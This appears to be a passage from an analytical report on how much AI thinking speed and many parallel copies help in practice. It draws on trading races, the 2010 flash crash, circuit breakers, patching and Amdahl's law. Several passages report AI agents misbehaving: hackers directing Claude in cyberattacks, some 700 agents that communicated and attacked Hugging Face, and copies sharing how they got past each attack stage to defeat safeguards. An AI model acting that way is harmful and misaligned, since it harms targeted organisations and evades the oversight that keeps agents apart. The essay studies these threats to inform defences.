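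Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used these failed messages to find the losers of each race. Their data covered about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and half were below 46 microseconds.

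The average race was worth about £2, and a trader who won it by a full second would have made no more than one who won it by 5 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the losing one but, by chance, passed through the exchange's systems faster.

Chance makes the advantage of a lead slightly gradual. If each side's arrival time varies along a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a side with an average lead of L wins with probability

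Φ(L/(σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose σ is 5 microseconds. With no lead, a side wins half the races. A lead of 7 microseconds raises that to 84 per cent, and a lead of 14 to 98 per cent. A lead of a full second is about 70,000 times as large as that, but can add only the last 2 points.

Six firms accounted for over 80 per cent of both wins and losses, mostly because they were racing each other. To keep up, trading firms pay for microwave links, undersea cables and space next to the exchanges' computers. If they all become faster together, none gains an advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They extrapolated this from London, and their estimates ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The races cost other investors about 50p for every £10,000 they trade.

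Speed makes these firms a lot of money but gives them little power over anyone, because each prize is small and another race starts within a minute. Acting first is much more dangerous when there is a single large prize and no second race.

The races also show that thinking fast is different from acting fast. A language model writing 100 tokens a second takes 10,000 microseconds to produce one token, so it would lose nearly all of these races. Trading firms win them with simple programs that their engineers wrote beforehand. An AI system could write such a program too, but its speed of thought would then matter almost only before the race.

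### Slowing down a StarCraft player

Most contests require more than one quick reaction. In late 2024, an independent researcher tested how much delay a language model could tolerate in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build and fight in real time. The model, GPT-3.5, was an OpenAI model that was already old. It received written descriptions of the game and replied with orders.

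In earlier research, the game paused for each reply, and GPT-3.5 won 11 of 20 games against the built-in opponent at its fifth difficulty level. When the game kept running while the model generated each reply, the model won no games at that level. The experimenter therefore switched to the easiest opponent and added delays to the model's usual response time of 6.15 seconds.

| Added delay | Total response time | Wins in ten games |
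|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2 seconds | 10 |
| 100% | 12.3 seconds | 10 |
| 200% | 18.5 seconds | 9 |
| 300% | 24.6 seconds | 7 |
| 400% | 30.8 seconds | 2 |
| 500% | 36.9 seconds | 0 |

The model did just as well when it took twice as long, but it lost most of its games when it took five times as long. It seems to have needed only enough speed to repair the damage from one attack before the next. In one game it had more than 12,000 minerals to spend and sensibly decided to build defences, but its entire army was 32 workers. Ten games per setting are too few to show exactly where performance collapsed, though a fall from ten wins to none is clearly more than bad luck.

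The delay also reduced how many orders the model could give. Each of its published replies contained ten orders, so it could give about 98 a minute at full speed but only 16 at the longest delay. The experiment can't show how many of the losses came from reacting late and how many from giving fewer orders.

A critic objected that GPT-3.5 had never learned to play slowly. A player who knew they could act only twice a minute would probably build automatic defences, which fire without orders, and concentrate on the economy and long-term plans. The experiment may therefore make slow systems look weaker, and so safer, than they are. The critic suggested training a new program at many relative speeds in a simpler game, so that it could learn the best strategy for each. The experimenter replied that a model that could reason for longer might notice it was too slow and change strategy without training.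 GPT-3.5's results don't show whether newer models would do this.

### The driver's reaction distance

People who supervise a fast AI system could find themselves in GPT-3.5's position, making sensible decisions too late. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, compares the problem to stopping a car. If a car travels at speed v, the driver takes time t to react and the brakes slow the car at rate a, the stopping distance is

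d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 30 metres a second, or 108 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes one second to react travels 30 metres before braking. If the brakes slow the car by 7.5 metres a second every second, the car needs another 60 metres to stop. Even brakes that stopped the car instantly wouldn't save a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, because the car would still travel 30 metres before the driver braked.

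The same reasoning applies to a process that does harm at a steady rate until somebody stops it:

harm = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

A faulty program that sends 50 wrong bills a second will have sent 90,000 if its owners take half an hour to stop it.

Grace and colleagues extend this to the future of humanity. AI may make events move much faster, but people need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response. At some point, people might have almost no influence over what happens, which would probably be bad for them.

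They also list several objections. AI may help detect problems faster as well as make them arrive faster, and it isn't clear that deliberate steering has done much to keep civilization alive so far. The argument would also apply to many other technologies, including some that don't seem worrying. The weakest step in the argument is from losing control for a few minutes to losing it permanently. People can also control a process without making every decision while it runs. For example, a car can brake automatically when its sensors detect a pedestrian.

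### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down over 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the executive summary of findings by the staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

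| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund's program starts selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have built up, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
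| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers automatically pause E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and soon begins to recover |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back to normal prices |

The fund's program aimed to sell contracts at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. When high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves, the volume rose and the program sold faster. It counted these trades the same way as sales to people who wanted to keep the contracts. The program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, whereas the fund had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number using a mix of automated and manual trading.

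The last part of the fall was too fast for anyone to stop. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, told investigators that the price fell 12.75 points, or more than 1 per cent, in about half a second. But the program had already been running for 13 minutes, so somebody at the fund could have turned it off before that.

After the pause, while prices recovered, the program sold more than twice as fast as before. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes and the other 40,000 in the next six. Fast selling therefore can't explain the crash unless buyers were also scarce. At the lowest point, offers to buy E-Mini contracts had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

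According to a *New York Times* report quoted by Drum (2010), investigators had found no market manipulation, only one firm abruptly protecting its investments. But in 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, although people still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

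Human caution made the next stage worse. Many firms had set their trading systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Some staff feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Others switched to manual trading, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could keep up with only a few shares. Many firms withdrew from the market entirely. For some shares, the only offers left were placeholders that nobody expected to use, so investors traded those shares for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

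The crash is evidence that automated systems can move too fast for people to follow, even if none of them has a harmful aim. It is much weaker evidence that people would then lose control permanently, because most prices returned to normal within about 20 minutes and officials could undo the most absurd trades.

### Pausing a market automatically

The five-second pause is evidence that rules made in advance can work faster than human supervision. CME Group credits the pause with giving traders time to enter new orders and restore the market. It has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its explanation. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might not be enough if major news caused a fall.

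Because the firms each paused separately, the market stayed open with hardly any buyers. A pause across the whole market stops buyers and sellers together. In June 2010, the SEC approved rules for such pauses in individual shares. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the rules required every US exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

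Larger pauses had their main test in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below its previous close. This happened on four days that month. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges wrote the report with advice from large trading firms, so they were partly judging their own rules.

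On the first three days, prices fell further after the index's 7 per cent drop had triggered a halt, and it closed 7.6, 9.5 and 12 per cent down. On the fourth it recovered slightly and closed 5.2 per cent down. On 16 March, the index crossed the 7 per cent threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its shares had completed their opening auctions. In the flash crash, traders who were willing to buy at a reasonable price could return after a pause, but in March 2020 many investors had good reasons to sell, and those reasons still applied after a 15-minute halt.

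Exchanges can also reduce the value of speed during normal trading. Several have proposed "speed bumps", which briefly delay some or all orders. Delaying every message equally would not change who comes first, but delaying only attempts to accept an offer gives the trader who made it time to cancel.

Aquilina and colleagues discuss a more thorough change called frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect all the orders that arrived within a short interval and process them together, so traders would compete on price instead of arrival time. If the interval is a tenth of a second and one trader is 10 microseconds faster than another, the lead matters only when news arrives so late in the interval that the faster trader's order gets in and the slower one's doesn't. If news is equally likely to arrive at any moment, that happens about one time in 10,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate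 from existing races that eliminating them would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 per cent. The estimate has not been drawn from an exchange that has adopted batch auctions.

### Patching software before an attacker uses the flaw

Software security involves a slower race. When someone publishes a flaw in a program, attackers can try to exploit it while users install a fix, called a patch. A patch installed the day before an attack protects a company from that flaw just as well as one installed a month before.

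VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) tracks how quickly attackers begin to use published flaws. The company, which sells data on these attacks, found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports figures on defenders from a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Newer figure |
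|---|---|---|
| Median time from publication to known exploitation (VulnCheck) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication (VulnCheck) | 28.9% in 2025 | 23.4% in the first half of 2026 |
| Median time to patch a flaw fully (CyberScoop) | 32 days in the previous year's report | 43 days in the 2026 report |
| Critical flaws on the US government's list of exploited flaws that organisations fully fixed (CyberScoop) | 38% in 2024 | 26% in 2025 |

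Attackers had started using about 39 per cent of VulnCheck's flaws within 31 days of publication, well before a typical organisation would have finished patching. Many organisations also never fully fix a flaw. Although 43 days is less than 80, this doesn't show that defenders usually win. When attackers use a flaw before anyone publishes it, faster patching can limit the damage but can't prevent the first attacks.

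*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an even shorter average time to exploitation of minus seven days, which means that attacks typically began a week before a patch existed. Its figures come from break-ins that the security company Mandiant investigated, so they cover different cases from VulnCheck's. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the number of newly published serious flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025.

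A simple model shows how much attackers would gain by moving faster. Suppose half of the vulnerable computers have a patch after 43 days, half of the rest after another 43, and so on. The share still vulnerable after t days is then

2^(−t/43)

An attacker who arrives after 80 days finds 28 per cent of the computers vulnerable, and one who arrives after 8 days finds 88 per cent. Arriving after 8 minutes is 1,440 times as fast as arriving after 8 days, but adds only about 12 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from arriving before most computers are patched, and arriving even earlier adds very little. Only the 43-day midpoint comes from data, and real organisations probably leave some computers unpatched for much longer than the model implies.

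AI may help attackers get ahead, but the figures so far don't show that it has caused the recent changes. VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, which is about the same share as for all flaws. Kutscher says most successful break-ins in 2025 still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

He also reports that the median time between one criminal group breaking into a network and another taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Much of the speed came from preparation, as in the trading races. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

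Defenders can prepare too. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and leave less dangerous ones for later (CISA, 2026). HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* reports that the deadline was shortened to three days. In the model, about 95 per cent of computers would still be vulnerable after three days, so an agency that met the deadline would be far ahead of a typical organisation.

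### Where nobody can call a halt

An exchange can pause trading because every order passes through its computers and every trader has agreed to its rules. It can also cancel some trades afterwards. No operator can pause all hacking on the internet, even for five seconds. A company can disconnect its own network, but this may cause some of the disruption to its business that the attacker wanted. It also can't recall data that an attacker has already copied.

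Military forces are even less likely to agree to a pause. Suppose two countries use automated systems to detect threats and respond to them. One system moves drones towards a border. The other treats this as preparation for an attack and jams the drones' signals, and the first responds by firing. Each system might follow its instructions, as the fund's program did in 2010, and together they could still start a fight that neither government chose. A government that paused its own systems would have no guarantee that its enemy would do the same. The more it believed that the first strike would decide the war, the less willing it would be to wait.

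No known war has started this way, so the concern rests on reasoning and on comparisons with events such as the flash crash. But human delay has prevented at least one dangerous response to a false warning. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. A program instructed to treat every such report as genuine would have passed it on.

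Countries can reduce the pressure to act first even without agreeing to a pause. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can still retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't have to decide within minutes whether a warning is real.

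## How far do physical processes and human pace hold a fast AI back?

A fast AI still has to wait for cells to grow, parts to arrive and people to reply. These delays slow it greatly in a laboratory or factory, but much less inside a computer network.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The rule now known as Amdahl's law applies to any job with a part that can go faster and a part that can't. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and an AI does a share f of it s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − f, and the accelerated share takes f/s, so

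speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If thinking takes up 90 per cent of the time spent on a job, and an AI thinks a thousand times faster but does the rest at the same speed, the job takes 0.1 + 0.0009 of its original time, which makes it about 9.9 times faster.

| Share of the job that is thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
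| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

If a job takes 100 days and 90 of them are spent thinking, thinking a thousand times faster cuts it to just over 10 days. Thinking a million times faster saves only about two more hours, whereas cutting the ten days not spent thinking to one would save nine days. Thinking a hundred times faster already makes such a job 9.2 times faster, and Critch's ten-million-fold speed-up would add little to that.

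The share of work that stays slow can shrink, though. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a press briefing that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, the other 10 per cent expands to fill people's time and they become about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, 2026). Amdahl's law gives the same tenfold limit when a tenth of the work can't be sped up. But in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that such gaps rarely last, because AI companies collect the tasks that a model fails at and train the next one on them. This training can fix gaps in a model's skills, but not physical limits such as how fast bacteria grow.

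### Amodei's five limits

Amodei, who trained as a biologist, discusses these limits in medicine in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asks what would still hold it back. He compares the problem to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots.

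The first limit Amodei lists is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and scientists often have to do experiments one after another because each builds on the last. Another limit is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are also too chaotic to predict far ahead. People impose further limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Finally, nothing can travel faster than light, and every computation needs some energy.

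These limits slow down a cure more than they slow down an attack, because a new medicine has to go through trials to show that it is safe and effective, and a weapon doesn't. How much the human limits hold an AI back also depends partly on its aims. Amodei expects a well-behaved system to respect the law but doesn't claim that others will.

He guesses that AI could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, which is at least as fast on average. The difference is that the first results take time. If a discovery takes six rounds of experiments and each round takes four months, it takes two years even if the thinking is instant. But an AI with enough laboratories could pursue a thousand discoveries at once, so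 it would produce none for two years and then might produce them all together.

Amodei's best example of progress limited by thinking is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A cleverer reader of the same journals might have seen this sooner. The idea probably looks easier in hindsight than it was, because biologists also needed experiments to find out what the system did in bacteria.

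In his 2026 essays, Amodei still recognizes these limits but takes less comfort from them. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his warning that the physical world may slow a fast AI down, but he now argues that an AI without a body could take over existing robots and self-driving cars, help to build new ones, or pay and manipulate people. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he presents human slowness as a danger to people rather than a limit on AI. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, J. R. R. Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest.

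Amodei's view of self-improving AI has changed more than his view of medical research. In 2024 he expected self-improvement to matter less than people might imagine, because the other limits would still slow progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls on companies to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives AI's growing role in building its own successors as one of his two reasons. Yet he still thinks that curing most major diseases could take 5 to 10 years. The two positions are compatible, because an AI could do serious harm through computers long before it could finish a decade of medical research.

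### Why machines can't keep up with thought

A fast mind would be more useful if it could make machines move faster too, but the energy this takes rises steeply. An object of mass m moving at speed v has energy

E = ½mv²

so moving a hundred times as fast takes 10,000 times the energy. Suppose the moving part of a robot arm weighs 10 kilograms and travels one metre in a second, speeding up for the first half of the distance and braking for the second.

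| | Movement in one second | Movement in a hundredth of a second |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 2 metres a second | 200 metres a second |
| Energy at top speed | 20 joules | 200,000 joules |
| Acceleration, compared with gravity | 0.4 times | About 4,000 times |

To move the arm 100 times as fast, the motor would have to supply 10,000 times the energy in a hundredth of the time, which takes a million times the power. The arm would also have to withstand 10,000 times the force. Engineers build equipment for its normal loads plus a safety margin, so the arm would break long before it reached that speed. Going twice as fast takes only four times the energy and eight times the power, which some machines could manage.

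If an AI hijacked a delivery drone, the drone would therefore fly about as fast as before, though the AI could react sooner and steer more precisely. In the earlier stopping-distance example, a driver who reacted instantly would stop in 60 metres instead of 90, but the brakes would still need those 60 metres.

### Delays in laboratories, software and offices

Designing a medicine can take a small fraction of the time needed to get it to patients. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic code in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that getting vaccines to everyone took about a year and a half. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only the first few days.

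AI played a larger part in a more recent drug. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a deadly lung disease and design a drug against it. This stage took about 18 months and ended in early 2021. The results of a trial in 71 patients came out in 2025, and the drug still needed larger trials. If AI had done the first stage instantly, those results would have arrived after a little over four years instead of nearly six.

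In software, people are often the slow part. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that coding models gave "maybe" a 15 to 20 per cent overall speed-up, although AI was already writing 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic. By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of that size implies that the models had taken over only 13 to 17 per cent of the work, if their share took no time at all. Typing code is a small part of software engineering, and people still had to decide what to build and check that it worked.

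Checking can use up the time that AI saves. In a 2025 METR study that Patel cites, experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20 per cent less productive. They spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up what the AI had written. Today's tools are much better, but they produce far more code to review. At their peak, the agents in the Bun port wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, keeping up would take about 195 people. Sumner avoided this bottleneck by using other agents as reviewers, but that meant people could not have read most of the code closely.

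Adoption takes longer still. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform the economy over decades because organisations can change only so fast. They cite electricity as a precedent, since it did little for factories' productivity for almost forty years, until owners redesigned their factories around it.

Amodei expects something much faster, though "not infinitely fast". He points out that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years. But large companies still adopt Anthropic's coding tool many months after start-ups do, because lawyers, security staff and several levels of management have to approve it. His revenue figures don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they don't measure how much customers have changed the way they work.

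Patel doubts that paperwork explains why companies are slow to adopt AI. An AI can read all of a company's files in minutes, and a company that has tested one copy knows what it will get from the next. Adopting AI should therefore be easier than hiring people, which companies do all the time. If they still prefer people for a job, the models probably can't do all of it yet. If Patel is right, a better model could end the delay quickly, but if Amodei is right, it would still have to wait for approval.

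Slow adoption gives less protection against criminals, who don't need a legal department's permission to use AI. It does limit what AI systems can access. For example, a company that hasn't connected an agent to its payment system can't lose money through that agent.

### Shorter routes and fewer trials

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up for a fixed set of steps, but a good planner can choose different ones. Suppose a group needs three months to plan a drone attack and nine to build and test the drones. An AI that planned instantly would cut the year to nine months. If it also realised that the group could buy suitable drones and have them within a month, the total would fall to one month. A human planner would probably think of that too, so choosing different steps gives an AI an advantage only when it finds shortcuts that people would miss.

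Shortcuts are easier to find in a digital attack than in a physical one. A hacker who can't quickly find a flaw in a company's software may be able to log in with a stolen password instead. In a physical attack, most alternatives still involve moving or making something.

An AI might also need fewer trials. Suppose an engineer has to find the right one of a machine's 1,024 settings, and each test takes a week and shows only whether a setting is too high or too low. The engineer can find it in ten weeks by always testing the middle of the remaining range. An AI that could rule out all but 32 settings by calculation would need five weeks. The engineer could finish in two weeks without AI, given equipment to run 31 tests at a time. Finishing in less than a week would require knowing the answer without a test.

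Needing fewer trials helps an attacker most in a physical attack, where each test takes time and may attract attention. An attacker can rehearse a digital attack on a private copy of the target's software, so needing fewer trials helps much less there.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) argues that calculation can't replace most experiments, because simulating the real world accurately enough would take too much computing power. A reader replied with a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, in which an AI works out how proteins fold, orders some by post, and within days has microscopic machines that build more machines. The critic answered that a parcel of protein is tiny, and that producing enough to challenge a government would take laboratories, permits and time.

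The reader then suggested that such machines could double in number every 100 seconds and collect uranium from the sea, producing a million nuclear missiles in about two hours. (The bacterium *E. coli* takes about 20 minutes to double, even in ideal conditions.) By another commenter's figures, the machines would have to process about half the water in the Mediterranean in that time, though the commenter miscalculated and said it would take more than the whole sea. The machines would soon have to wait for raw material, however fast they multiplied.

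One part of Yudkowsky's scenario has since come true. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of most proteins well. Finding each shape used to take months of laboratory work, so calculation can replace some important experiments. But no self-building machines have followed, which suggests that the later steps are much harder to skip.

### Hiring people and using existing machines

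An AI without a body can pay people to act for it. Amodei points out that people already do a lot for someone they have never met. Hired people work at human speed, but they give an AI access to places it can't reach. A digital attack may need only one person's help, such as an employee who reveals a password.

A physical attack usually needs more, and each is a chance of discovery. If each of 50 helpers has a 2 per cent chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one does is

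1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

This assumes that the helpers understand enough to be suspicious. Someone who delivers one harmless-looking part may have no reason to report it.

In the biological attacks that worry Amodei most, a human attacker does the work. He fears that AI could guide someone of ordinary ability through a process that now takes expert skill. He expects this to take weeks or months, so it would hardly matter whether the AI answered in a second or a minute. The danger depends on how good its advice is and whether the developer's safeguards block it. He concedes that many would-be attackers may lack the patience. After a release, though, slowness would hurt the defenders, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise vaccines and treatment.

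An attacker can cause physical harm more quickly by taking over existing machines. In December 2015, hackers remotely switched off parts of Ukraine's power grid without having to build or move anything, and about 225,000 customers lost electricity. The hackers took at least six months to prepare, and a faster attacker might have saved much of that time. But they could do only what the grid's controls allowed, and engineers restored power within hours by operating the switches by hand.

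### Where few steps are slow

In a purely digital attack, a fast AI keeps more of its advantage. AISI estimated that its simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert 20 hours. Suppose the expert spends 19 of those hours thinking and typing, and one waiting for programs and the network. An equally skilled AI that thought and typed a hundred times as fast would finish in about 1.2 hours.

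People have still been a bottleneck in real attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed had the Chinese government's backing had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. If those percentages measured time, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to between five and ten times. Claude also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

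More reliable agents would need less checking. According to The Indian Express, Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, agents with harmful aims could create lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast comes from someone who sells AI, but the reasoning fits Amdahl's law, because software can copy itself between computers without waiting for a factory or, in many cases, for a person.

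Defenders can add slow steps on purpose. If a system allows three guesses a minute, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes takes more than 55 hours, however fast the attacker thinks. But such a limit often applies to each account separately, so an attacker willing to break into any account could make a few guesses at each of thousands.

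## Do a thousand copies achieve a thousand times as much?

A thousand copies of an AI model can do a thousand times as much as one if the work splits into separate pieces. If each step depends on the one before, they may achieve no more than one copy would, and sometimes less. Most large tasks fall between these extremes, and the gain depends on how well the copies share what they find and how often they make the same mistakes. An unplanned test of this came in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

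### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Suppose a company wants to search a million contracts for one clause. A thousand copies can take a thousand contracts each and finish in a thousandth of the time, because no copy needs another's results. Each can also give its contracts full attention, whereas Kasparov had to divide his among several boards. In a treasure hunt, however, the hunters need each clue to find the next, so a thousand who start together will reach the treasure no sooner than the fastest of them would alone.

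Many jobs have steps of both kinds, and Amdahl's law then limits the gain from extra copies just as it limits the gain from speed. Copies also have a cost that one fast thinker avoids, because they have to keep each other informed. Suppose a job would take one copy W hours, the work divides perfectly, and each copy on the team adds c hours of coordination. With n copies, the job takes

W/n + cn hours

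The total time falls and then rises as n grows, and is shortest when n = √(W/c). If W is 1,000 hours and c is six minutes, the fastest team has 100 copies and finishes in 20 hours, which is 50 times as fast as one copy. A thousand copies would spend one hour on the work and 100 hours on coordination, so they would take about five times as long as 100 copies. Better organisation can reduce c, for example by letting small groups settle most questions among themselves.

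### Many attempts at the same thing

Copies can also all attempt the same task. If each copy succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k copies succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that they all fail.

| Chance of success for one copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
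| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

When a single copy is very unlikely to succeed, the gain is almost proportional to the number of copies. A thousand copies turn a chance of 1 in 100,000 into nearly 1 in 100. But if one copy already succeeds 30 per cent of the time, more copies can raise the chance of success by at most a factor of 3.3, and ten copies provide nearly all of that gain. Claude Mythos Preview already has that success rate on AISI's simulated attack on a company, which it finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Extra copies therefore matter most for tasks that a single copy would almost never manage. The formula also assumes that failed attempts don't alert the target.

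Communication can matter more than numbers when a task has several stages. Suppose an attack has three stages, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of getting through each one. A copy working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through all three. For a thousand copies that never communicate, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01³)^1000 ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that the first copy through each stage tells the others how it got through. The group then needs only one success at each stage, and its chance is

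(1 − 0.99^1000)³ ≈ 99.99%

Both groups have the same number of equally skilled copies. Keeping agents from communicating can therefore be a much stronger safeguard than reducing their number. With only 100 copies, the group that communicates would still succeed about a quarter of the time.

### Why copies fail together

These formulas overestimate what copies of one model can do, because the copies' failures are not independent. The copies have identical weights, so they have the same knowledge and the same gaps. A model chooses its tokens partly at random, so its copies try somewhat different approaches. But running more copies won't produce an idea that the model has no chance of generating.

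Suppose a model breaks into company networks in 1 per cent of its attempts. This could be because each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success against any network, or because one network in ten has a flaw that the model finds in 10 per cent of its attempts and it can't break into the other nine. If a thousand copies attacked the same network, they would almost certainly get in in the first case, but would have only about a one in ten chance in the second.

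| Copies attacking a network | Average success if every network has a 1% chance | Average success if only one network in ten is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10% |

More generally, if the chance of success P varies from one target to another, then

average of [1 − (1 − P)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − average of P)^k

Using a model's average success rate in the simple formula therefore gives too high an answer whenever some targets are harder than others and k is more than one.

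GPT-6 Astra's attempts at the Erdős problems follow this pattern. With one attempt at each, it solved about 3 per cent of them. It also solved one of them six times out of six, which would almost never happen if it had a 3 per cent chance on every problem.

Having the copies vote has the same weakness. If 1,001 people each answer a two-choice question correctly 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the majority will almost always be right. But if 1,001 copies all get the same 40 per cent of questions wrong, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single copy.

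### Teams with a fixed budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams to find out which tasks benefit from more agents. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using six sets of tasks and nine models from three companies. Each team had the same total token budget as a single agent, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt.

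The table compares a single agent with two kinds of team. In one, independent agents had no contact with each other, and the system simply joined their answers. In the other, a coordinator gave out the work and checked the results.

| Test | One agent | Independent agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
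| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Financial research gained most because it divides naturally. One agent could look at news and regulation, another at company filings, and a third at the effects on the business, while a single agent had to do these one after another. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the last. A single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting them. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check supplies that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting. The team used much of its budget on messages.

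Teams whose members debated as equals did slightly better than a single agent on web research and office tasks. But across all the tests and types of team, working together lowered the score by an average of only 0.3 per cent.

Nothing in the independent agents' arrangement picked out the best answer, so their poor results don't show that repeated attempts are useless. The study's claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times is based on an estimate, from the agents' records, of the extra work their errors caused. The number of failed tasks increased by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

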